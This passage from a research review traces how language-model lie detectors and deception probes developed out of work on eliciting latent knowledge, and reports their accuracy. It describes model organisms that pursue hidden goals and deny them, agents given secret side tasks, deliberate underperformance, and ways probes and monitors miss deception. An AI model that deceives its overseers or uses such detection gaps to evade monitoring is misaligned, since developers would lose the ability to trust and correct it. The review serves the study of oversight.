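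They tested the probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The probes' advantage was clearer with false alarms held to 1%, when one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the secret instructions affect the agent's activations but aren't shown to the text monitors. However, a probe would still need to do more than recognise the instructions, because steps taken before the agent began its secret task count as honest.

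Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven kinds of model organism from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The largest probe had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. But its median AUROC of 0.908 was no better than the 0.913 from a much simpler method, which was to ask the model whether it had been truthful and compare the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

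Their own model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. With free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, a probe could miss a hidden goal because the auditor questioned the wrong persona.

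Natarajan and colleagues studied specialised probes rather than one large, general detector. They trained honesty-instruction probes with 57 pairs of instructions, many aimed at one type of deception, such as exaggeration or concealment. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the layer or the facts used. Over ten datasets, probes trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.721 for the best single alternative. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so this figure overstates what a user could expect. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that specialised probes also help when the type of deception is known in advance.

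### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure success. On Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, the honesty-instruction probe is close to chance by balanced accuracy (0.52) but moderately good by AUROC (0.75). The AUROC is the right figure to compare with Hollinsworth and colleagues' median of 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues also selected clearer cases, keeping only lies that a monitor detected in the model's reasoning and honest denials that it didn't flag.

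The remaining gap probably reflects better training data and a better way of reading the probe. A probe trained only on instructions to be honest or dishonest can learn to detect the instruction itself. A shortcut that works across 28 sources is much harder to find, especially when the same word is sometimes honest and sometimes a lie. On the agent tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving when the training data ran out. Model size also matters, since their probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family, and Natarajan and colleagues' main results come from a model with 9 billion parameters.

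More data doesn't always help, though. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples of lies and honest replies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, and combining more datasets didn't raise it. Label quality may partly explain why these results differ from those of Hollinsworth and colleagues. A stronger model's review changed about 25% of Hopkins and colleagues' original labels, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of theirs are wrong.

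A high score can also come from a confounder nobody has tested for. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues examined sandbagging detectors that read the text a model produces. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because the detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. This confounder can't explain Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on hidden goals, because each of their tests compares true and false denials from a single model.

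Cooney and colleagues think that whether a detector is good enough depends on how much people intend to rely on it. They consider it plausible that current methods could help auditors as one tool among several, but think these methods are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence.

### Research and products

AI companies' published research on lie detection doesn't show that they use it on their products. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe was an Anthropic research project. Hopkins and colleagues' study came out of the company's fellowship programme and appeared on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Hollinsworth and colleagues say the most advanced monitoring of AI agents relies on reading text, and they urge developers to add probes because these cost far less to run. They also mention production systems that read activations for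 other purposes, citing work on defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

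## How much of today's detectors comes from eliciting latent knowledge

The ELK agenda supplied few of the parts of today's lie detectors, but it helped to shape the question that some of them address, mainly through CCS. Linguistic probing and Mielke and colleagues' chatbot calibrator both predate the ELK report of December 2021, so the report can't have influenced them. The later cases have more mixed origins. Each entry below names the source of one part and, after the colon, the evidence for it:

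| Case | Instrument | Training data | Question | Way of testing | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, 2022 | General machine learning: a standard linear probe with a new loss | Existing language benchmarks: named in the paper | ELK and earlier alignment work: both cited | Its own: comparison with the model's answers | Alignment: Open Philanthropy fellowship, advice from Christiano |
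| SAPLMA, 2023 | General machine learning: an ordinary network, no probing papers cited | Its own: a new true-false dataset | Hallucination: stated motive | Its own: held-out topics | Israeli public funds: acknowledged |
| ITI, 2023 | Probing: Alain and Bengio cited | Truthful-AI research: TruthfulQA | CCS: "We follow CCS" | Truthful-AI research: TruthfulQA | US public funds, advice from Burns: acknowledged |
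| Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, 2023 | Probing: Alain and Bengio cited | Mostly its own: new simple statements | ELK: report cited for the aim | Critics of probes: Levinstein and Herrmann's negations | ITI and EleutherAI researchers: thanked |
| Quirky models, 2023 | Probing and CCS: linear probes on contrast pairs | Its own: 12 new datasets | ELK: stated aim | ELK: probes trained on easy questions, tested on harder ones | EleutherAI: its ELK project |
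| Hallucination detectors, from 2023 | Probing: cited by several teams | Question answering: quizzes and checked answers | Hallucination: stated motive | Question answering: standard benchmarks | Mixed: some alignment grants |
| Deception probes, from 2024 | Probing, through truth probes: cited | SAPLMA, Marks and Tegmark, role-play: reused data | Deceptive AI: stated motive | Alignment: model organisms, Liars' Bench | Mostly alignment groups, some public funds: affiliations and acknowledgements |

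### Borrowed data and shared people

The training data is the easiest part to trace, because researchers reuse one another's statements. Of the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt, two use SAPLMA's scientific facts, one uses Marks and Tegmark's statements, and one uses role-play scenarios modelled on those of Pacchiardi and colleagues. The new probe combines Marks and Tegmark's statements with SAPLMA's chemical elements. So a dataset that Azaria and Mitchell made out of concern about hallucination now helps train detectors of deliberate deception. ELK's only connection to this data is through Marks and Tegmark, who took their aim from the ELK report but wrote the statements themselves.

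It is harder to tell whether the tests come from ELK. Von Klinski and colleagues' test with Nora, who privately holds a false belief, closely resembles the ELK report's choice between a human simulator and a direct translator. But they present their results as concrete evidence for concerns raised by Levinstein and Herrmann, among others. Levinstein and Herrmann came from philosophy, and their criticism covered SAPLMA as much as CCS.

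ELK's influence is more visible in the people who worked on these detectors. Alex Mallen led the quirky-models study, co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, and advised the researchers behind *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), an early study of models instructed to lie. That project began in a training programme for alignment engineers and ran on computers EleutherAI provided. Samuel Marks, whose truth-direction paper starts from ELK's question, later co-wrote Liars' Bench. Jared Kaplan gave Burns early suggestions and resources for CCS and co-wrote MacDiarmid's work on the sleeper-agent probe. Ideas from ELK could easily have spread through these people without being cited.

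Owain Evans connects just as many of these projects, but he had co-written both TruthfulQA and a long paper on truthful AI in 2021, before the ELK report appeared. He then commented on a draft by Kadavath and colleagues, discussed ITI with Li and colleagues, and co-wrote Pacchiardi and colleagues' lie detector. Burns and Zou both cite the truthful-AI paper. Among the alignment agendas of 2021, truthful AI has at least as good a claim as ELK to credit for interest in whether models tell the truth.

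### What ten reference lists show

Citations give a rough check on these impressions. The count below includes two papers not yet discussed. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from hallucination inside a model. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia, its intermediate and late layers were already predicting "Sydney" or "Melbourne" at the formatting tokens before the reply. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its false answers to roughly its hallucination rate when not told to lie. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tries to locate the point in a model's written reasoning where it commits to deceiving.

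| Paper | ELK report | CCS | SAPLMA | Alain and Bengio (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell, 2023 | No | Yes | Own paper | No |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marks and Tegmark, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Localizing Lying in Llama*, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huan and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
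| Obeso and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *The Point of No Return*, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
| von Klinski and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 10 |

Marks and Tegmark and Zou and colleagues also cite ITI, while von Klinski and colleagues, writing three years later, do not.

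These ten papers are not a random sample, and a different selection would change the totals. The quirky-models study and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* both present probes as an approach to ELK and cite the report. Adding them would make the count three of twelve, but the difference between CCS and the ELK report would still be large.

A citation doesn't prove influence. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, cited CCS only after settling on their own method. Researchers also cite papers out of courtesy, or because a reviewer asked them to.

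A missing citation doesn't rule out influence either. Papers often leave well-known tools and ideas uncited. For example, *Localizing Lying in Llama* uses the existing technique of probing without citing Alain and Bengio. Li and colleagues use the phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" without citing the report it came from. Six of the seven papers that cite CCS do not cite that report, so ELK may have influenced them indirectly, through CCS.

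How much ELK indirectly influenced these researchers through CCS depends on what they used CCS for. Von Klinski and colleagues cite it, along with SAPLMA and Marks and Tegmark's paper, for the discovery that models internally separate well-known true and false statements. SAPLMA supports that discovery independently of ELK.

### The case for a large share

The case for giving ELK a lot of credit starts with the research question. The linguists asked what grammar a network had learned, and Mielke and colleagues asked whether a chatbot was likely to be right, both questions whose answers a person could check. Burns and colleagues asked what a model knows when its output can't be trusted and nobody can supply the answer.

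Burns and colleagues also described a lie detector in December 2022, more than a year before the first deception probes. Their example was AI agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation in which players have reasons to lie to each other. The agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect, yet still represent internally that they are lying. A method like CCS might then find a representation of truth that contradicts what the agents say.

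The idea also reached people who later built such probes. CCS drew a lot of interest from alignment researchers, partly because it was an experiment that seemed to make progress on ELK, which was still a new and exciting problem. Within a year, Li and colleagues followed CCS, Marks and Tegmark compared their probes with it, and Zou and colleagues cited it as a predecessor.

EleutherAI's history is the best single piece of evidence, because the group went from working on ELK to building lie detectors. Its project page credits Christiano and colleagues with identifying the ELK problem and says the group is building on CCS. The page warns that asking a model what it thinks is potentially dangerous if the model has learned deceptive behaviour. The quirky models came out of this work, and EleutherAI led a lie-detection contest for most of July 2026.

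Even the failure of CCS was useful. Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism of CCS and SAPLMA led Lennart Bürger to work out why probes get negated statements wrong. Bürger and von Klinski, who are co-authors on a newer probe, train it on negated statements because of this problem. Farquhar and colleagues, who were working on ELK, showed how easily a probe can pick up a simulated person's opinion instead of the truth. Researchers might have taken much longer to look for such confounders if nobody had been so hopeful about CCS.

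### The case for a small share

Almost everything in a modern detector came from outside the eliciting-latent-knowledge agenda. Linear probes date from 2016 at the latest, and Mielke and colleagues were predicting a chatbot's mistakes from its hidden states in 2020. CCS added a way to find truth without labels, which later researchers mostly dropped. In ITI, the difference of means between labelled examples beat the CCS direction, and ordinary logistic regression, which also needs labels, worked best on the quirky models. All the probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared use examples with known labels, from a single "yes" and "no" to the 129,776 replies in DolusChat.

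Like these probes, the reporter in the ELK report learns from cases that people can check, so labels alone don't separate the probes from ELK. The difference is that the report is about what happens afterwards, in cases nobody can check, while researchers test today's detectors almost entirely on lies they already know to be lies.

The question was not entirely new either. Burns and colleagues cite a March 2021 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues on models that produce convincing falsehoods or deceive people. They also cite 2018 proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and write that ELK "reframes this issue". People were already working on how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors before the ELK report appeared. Christiano co-wrote two of the 2018 proposals, so he may deserve more credit than the report does.

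By the time deception probes became common, their builders also had more immediate reasons for making them. Von Klinski and colleagues point to models that have faked agreement with their developers' aims or deliberately underperformed on evaluations. Such behaviour is reason enough to want a detector, even without the thought experiment about a diamond. German and European public funds paid for the von Klinski study, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the 2026 contest.

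The contest result is also awkward for the ELK tradition, because EleutherAI got most of its score from a language-model judge that read the transcripts. EleutherAI used its activation probe only when a conversation involved software tools and the reply contained no factual claim that the judge could check. Each of the five linear probes it tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

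The case for a small share is stronger for the components of detectors. ELK contributed no instrument and little data, and its distinctive way of testing, with easy questions first and hard ones later, is still unusual. The case for a large share is strongest on ELK's influence on researchers. CCS brought a group of alignment researchers to the study of truth in activations, and ELK was part of the reason they paid attention. That influence is clear in work on truth directions, weaker in deception probes, and close to absent in hallucination detection.

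### How researchers tell the history

Published accounts of where detectors came from differ depending on who is writing. Von Klinski and colleagues give the builders' account, in which early work found that models separate true from false statements, later researchers applied this to lies that a model generates itself, and others then detected broader kinds of deception. They include CCS in the first step and do not mention ELK.

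Despite its past work on eliciting latent knowledge, EleutherAI gives a practical explanation. It calls lie detection a very new field and says that the wider research community could take it up only recently, once openly available models were capable enough for questions about deception to make sense. Huan and colleagues are more critical, writing that most earlier work conflates hallucination with intentional deception. That criticism is fair to SAPLMA, whose paper mentions lying in its title but uses data that contains no lies, and less fair to the 2023 studies that told models to lie.

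People who work on ELK itself see its connection to truth probes differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) counts interpretability methods that predict a model's beliefs among the attempts on parts of the ELK problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses the definition that Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which ELK is the search for patterns in activations that correspond to the truth, and concludes that probes may be a promising approach to it. The original ELK report was about training a reporter, and probes were only a minor part of it. Under the 2023 definition, every truth probe looks like ELK research, even if its builders had never heard of ELK.

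The least favourable judgments of CCS come from people who had high hopes for it. Farquhar and colleagues almost gave up on it as a direct help with alignment. Others in the alignment community have since concluded that they overrated its results, though they still think well of the ideas behind it. These judgments don't settle whether ELK was a good problem to work on.

### If the ELK report had never appeared

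Most of today's detectors would probably exist even without the work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The best evidence is the SAPLMA preprint, which Azaria and Mitchell submitted on 26 April 2023, less than five months after CCS, and which cites neither CCS nor the ELK report. Supervised truth probes would therefore have arrived at about the same time. So would hallucination detectors, since chatbots were giving wrong answers to millions of people and several teams wanted a way to flag them.

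The release of open models probably influenced the timing of these detectors more than any research agenda did. Training a probe requires access to a model's activations, and Azaria and Mitchell could train theirs because Meta had released OPT and Llama 2, which it did independently of the ELK report.

ELK's influence on deception probes is less certain. Zou and colleagues were worried about AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, a concern older than ELK, and they took their statements from SAPLMA. MacDiarmid and colleagues needed a way to catch the sleeper agents their own company had trained. Both groups therefore had reasons independent of ELK to look for a direction that separates honest from dishonest behaviour. But both also worked in a community that had spent the previous year discussing CCS, and without it they might have tried something else first. That could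 plausibly have delayed deception probes by some months, but probably not by many years.

It is unclear whether CCS would exist without ELK, but Burns might well have published a similar paper. His first version came from his own intuition and resembled earlier work on word embeddings. He also expected human supervision to become less effective as models took on more complex work, which is a reason to avoid labels that doesn't depend on ELK. Without ELK, fewer people would have recognised the paper as an attack on a famous problem, and it would probably have attracted less follow-up work and fewer critics.

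The quirky models are the part of this work least likely to exist without ELK. Their design makes sense only for testing whether a probe fitted where a model is truthful still works where it isn't, and whether a probe trained on easy questions works on hard ones. Hallucination researchers do related tests on new subjects, but they rarely train on easy questions in order to test on hard ones. Without ELK, fewer people would also ask whether a probe has found what the model believes or what a well-informed person would believe. Philosophers had raised a version of that question, but fewer of the people building detectors would have paid attention to it.

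### Has any detector solved ELK's own problem?

No detector has solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A solution would have to keep working when a system knows something that no person can check, and there is now a proof that one obvious approach can't be guaranteed to work.

Friedl and colleagues describe the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. Developers can observe some of these variables directly, and the rest are latent. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can reward an answer about it only if the answer agrees with what they infer from the measurements.

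Suppose the developers assume that every warm, dry day was sunny, and this is true of every day in training. A system that reports its own best guess will then give the same answers, and earn the same rewards, as a system that predicts the developers' verdict. Now suppose that a warm, dry day after training has thick cloud, which either system can work out from a faint pattern in the measurements. The honest system answers "cloudy", while the other answers "sunny", which the developers would mark as correct.

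The second system is the ELK report's human simulator. Since rewards can depend only on what the developers observe, a system that predicts their verdict earns the highest possible reward however the weather changes. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses only feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still produce one by luck, or because honesty is easier to learn. They also show that correct feedback can encourage honest answers under some conditions.

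This theorem doesn't strictly apply to probes, because they read activations as well as behaviour, but probes face the same underlying difficulty. A probe trained on labelled statements can track any feature that matches the labels, and on statements that people can label, what the model believes matches what careful people believe almost perfectly. Looking inside the model lets researchers do more, such as change an activation and see what happens, but they still can't tell which of two matching features they have found.

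The experiments so far have not covered the hard cases. Even when Mallen and colleagues tested the quirky models on harder questions, they had planted the errors and knew all the answers. Another condition, named by Burns and colleagues, is that the model has to be actively evaluating whether the input is true, and it isn't clear when models do that. A system could use its knowledge of a stolen diamond to predict a video without representing whether the sentence "The diamond is safe" is true.

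EleutherAI ran into ELK's problem again at the end of its contest. Its judge relied partly on its own knowledge and had 9 billion parameters, while the models it examined had 27 to 120 billion. EleutherAI says it is unclear how a judge weaker than the model it examines could work when detecting a lie requires weighing evidence and making judgement calls rather than checking a fact. It also notes that a model doing long research tasks may mislead by leaving things out, without making a false claim.

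Some researchers now approach the problem through training instead of detection. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the ELK report's distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator, and cites CCS and Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Its method trains a model under oversight standards ranging from poor to good and tells the model which one applies. The hope is that the deployed model can then behave as though an ideal evaluator were judging it. If the feedback depends only on behaviour, the theorem applies here too, so the method may work but isn't guaranteed to.

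How useful probes are for ELK depends largely on how simply a model stores facts that people don't know. If it represents their truth along the same direction as the truth of "Paris is the capital of France", a probe trained on capital cities could work on them too, and ELK would be much easier in practice than in the worst case. The ELK report's hard cases are those without such a simple readout. Transfer between statements about cities, Spanish words and arithmetic is mildly encouraging, but people know the answers to all of those. A better test would record a probe's outputs on questions that nobody can answer yet, and score them once someone can.
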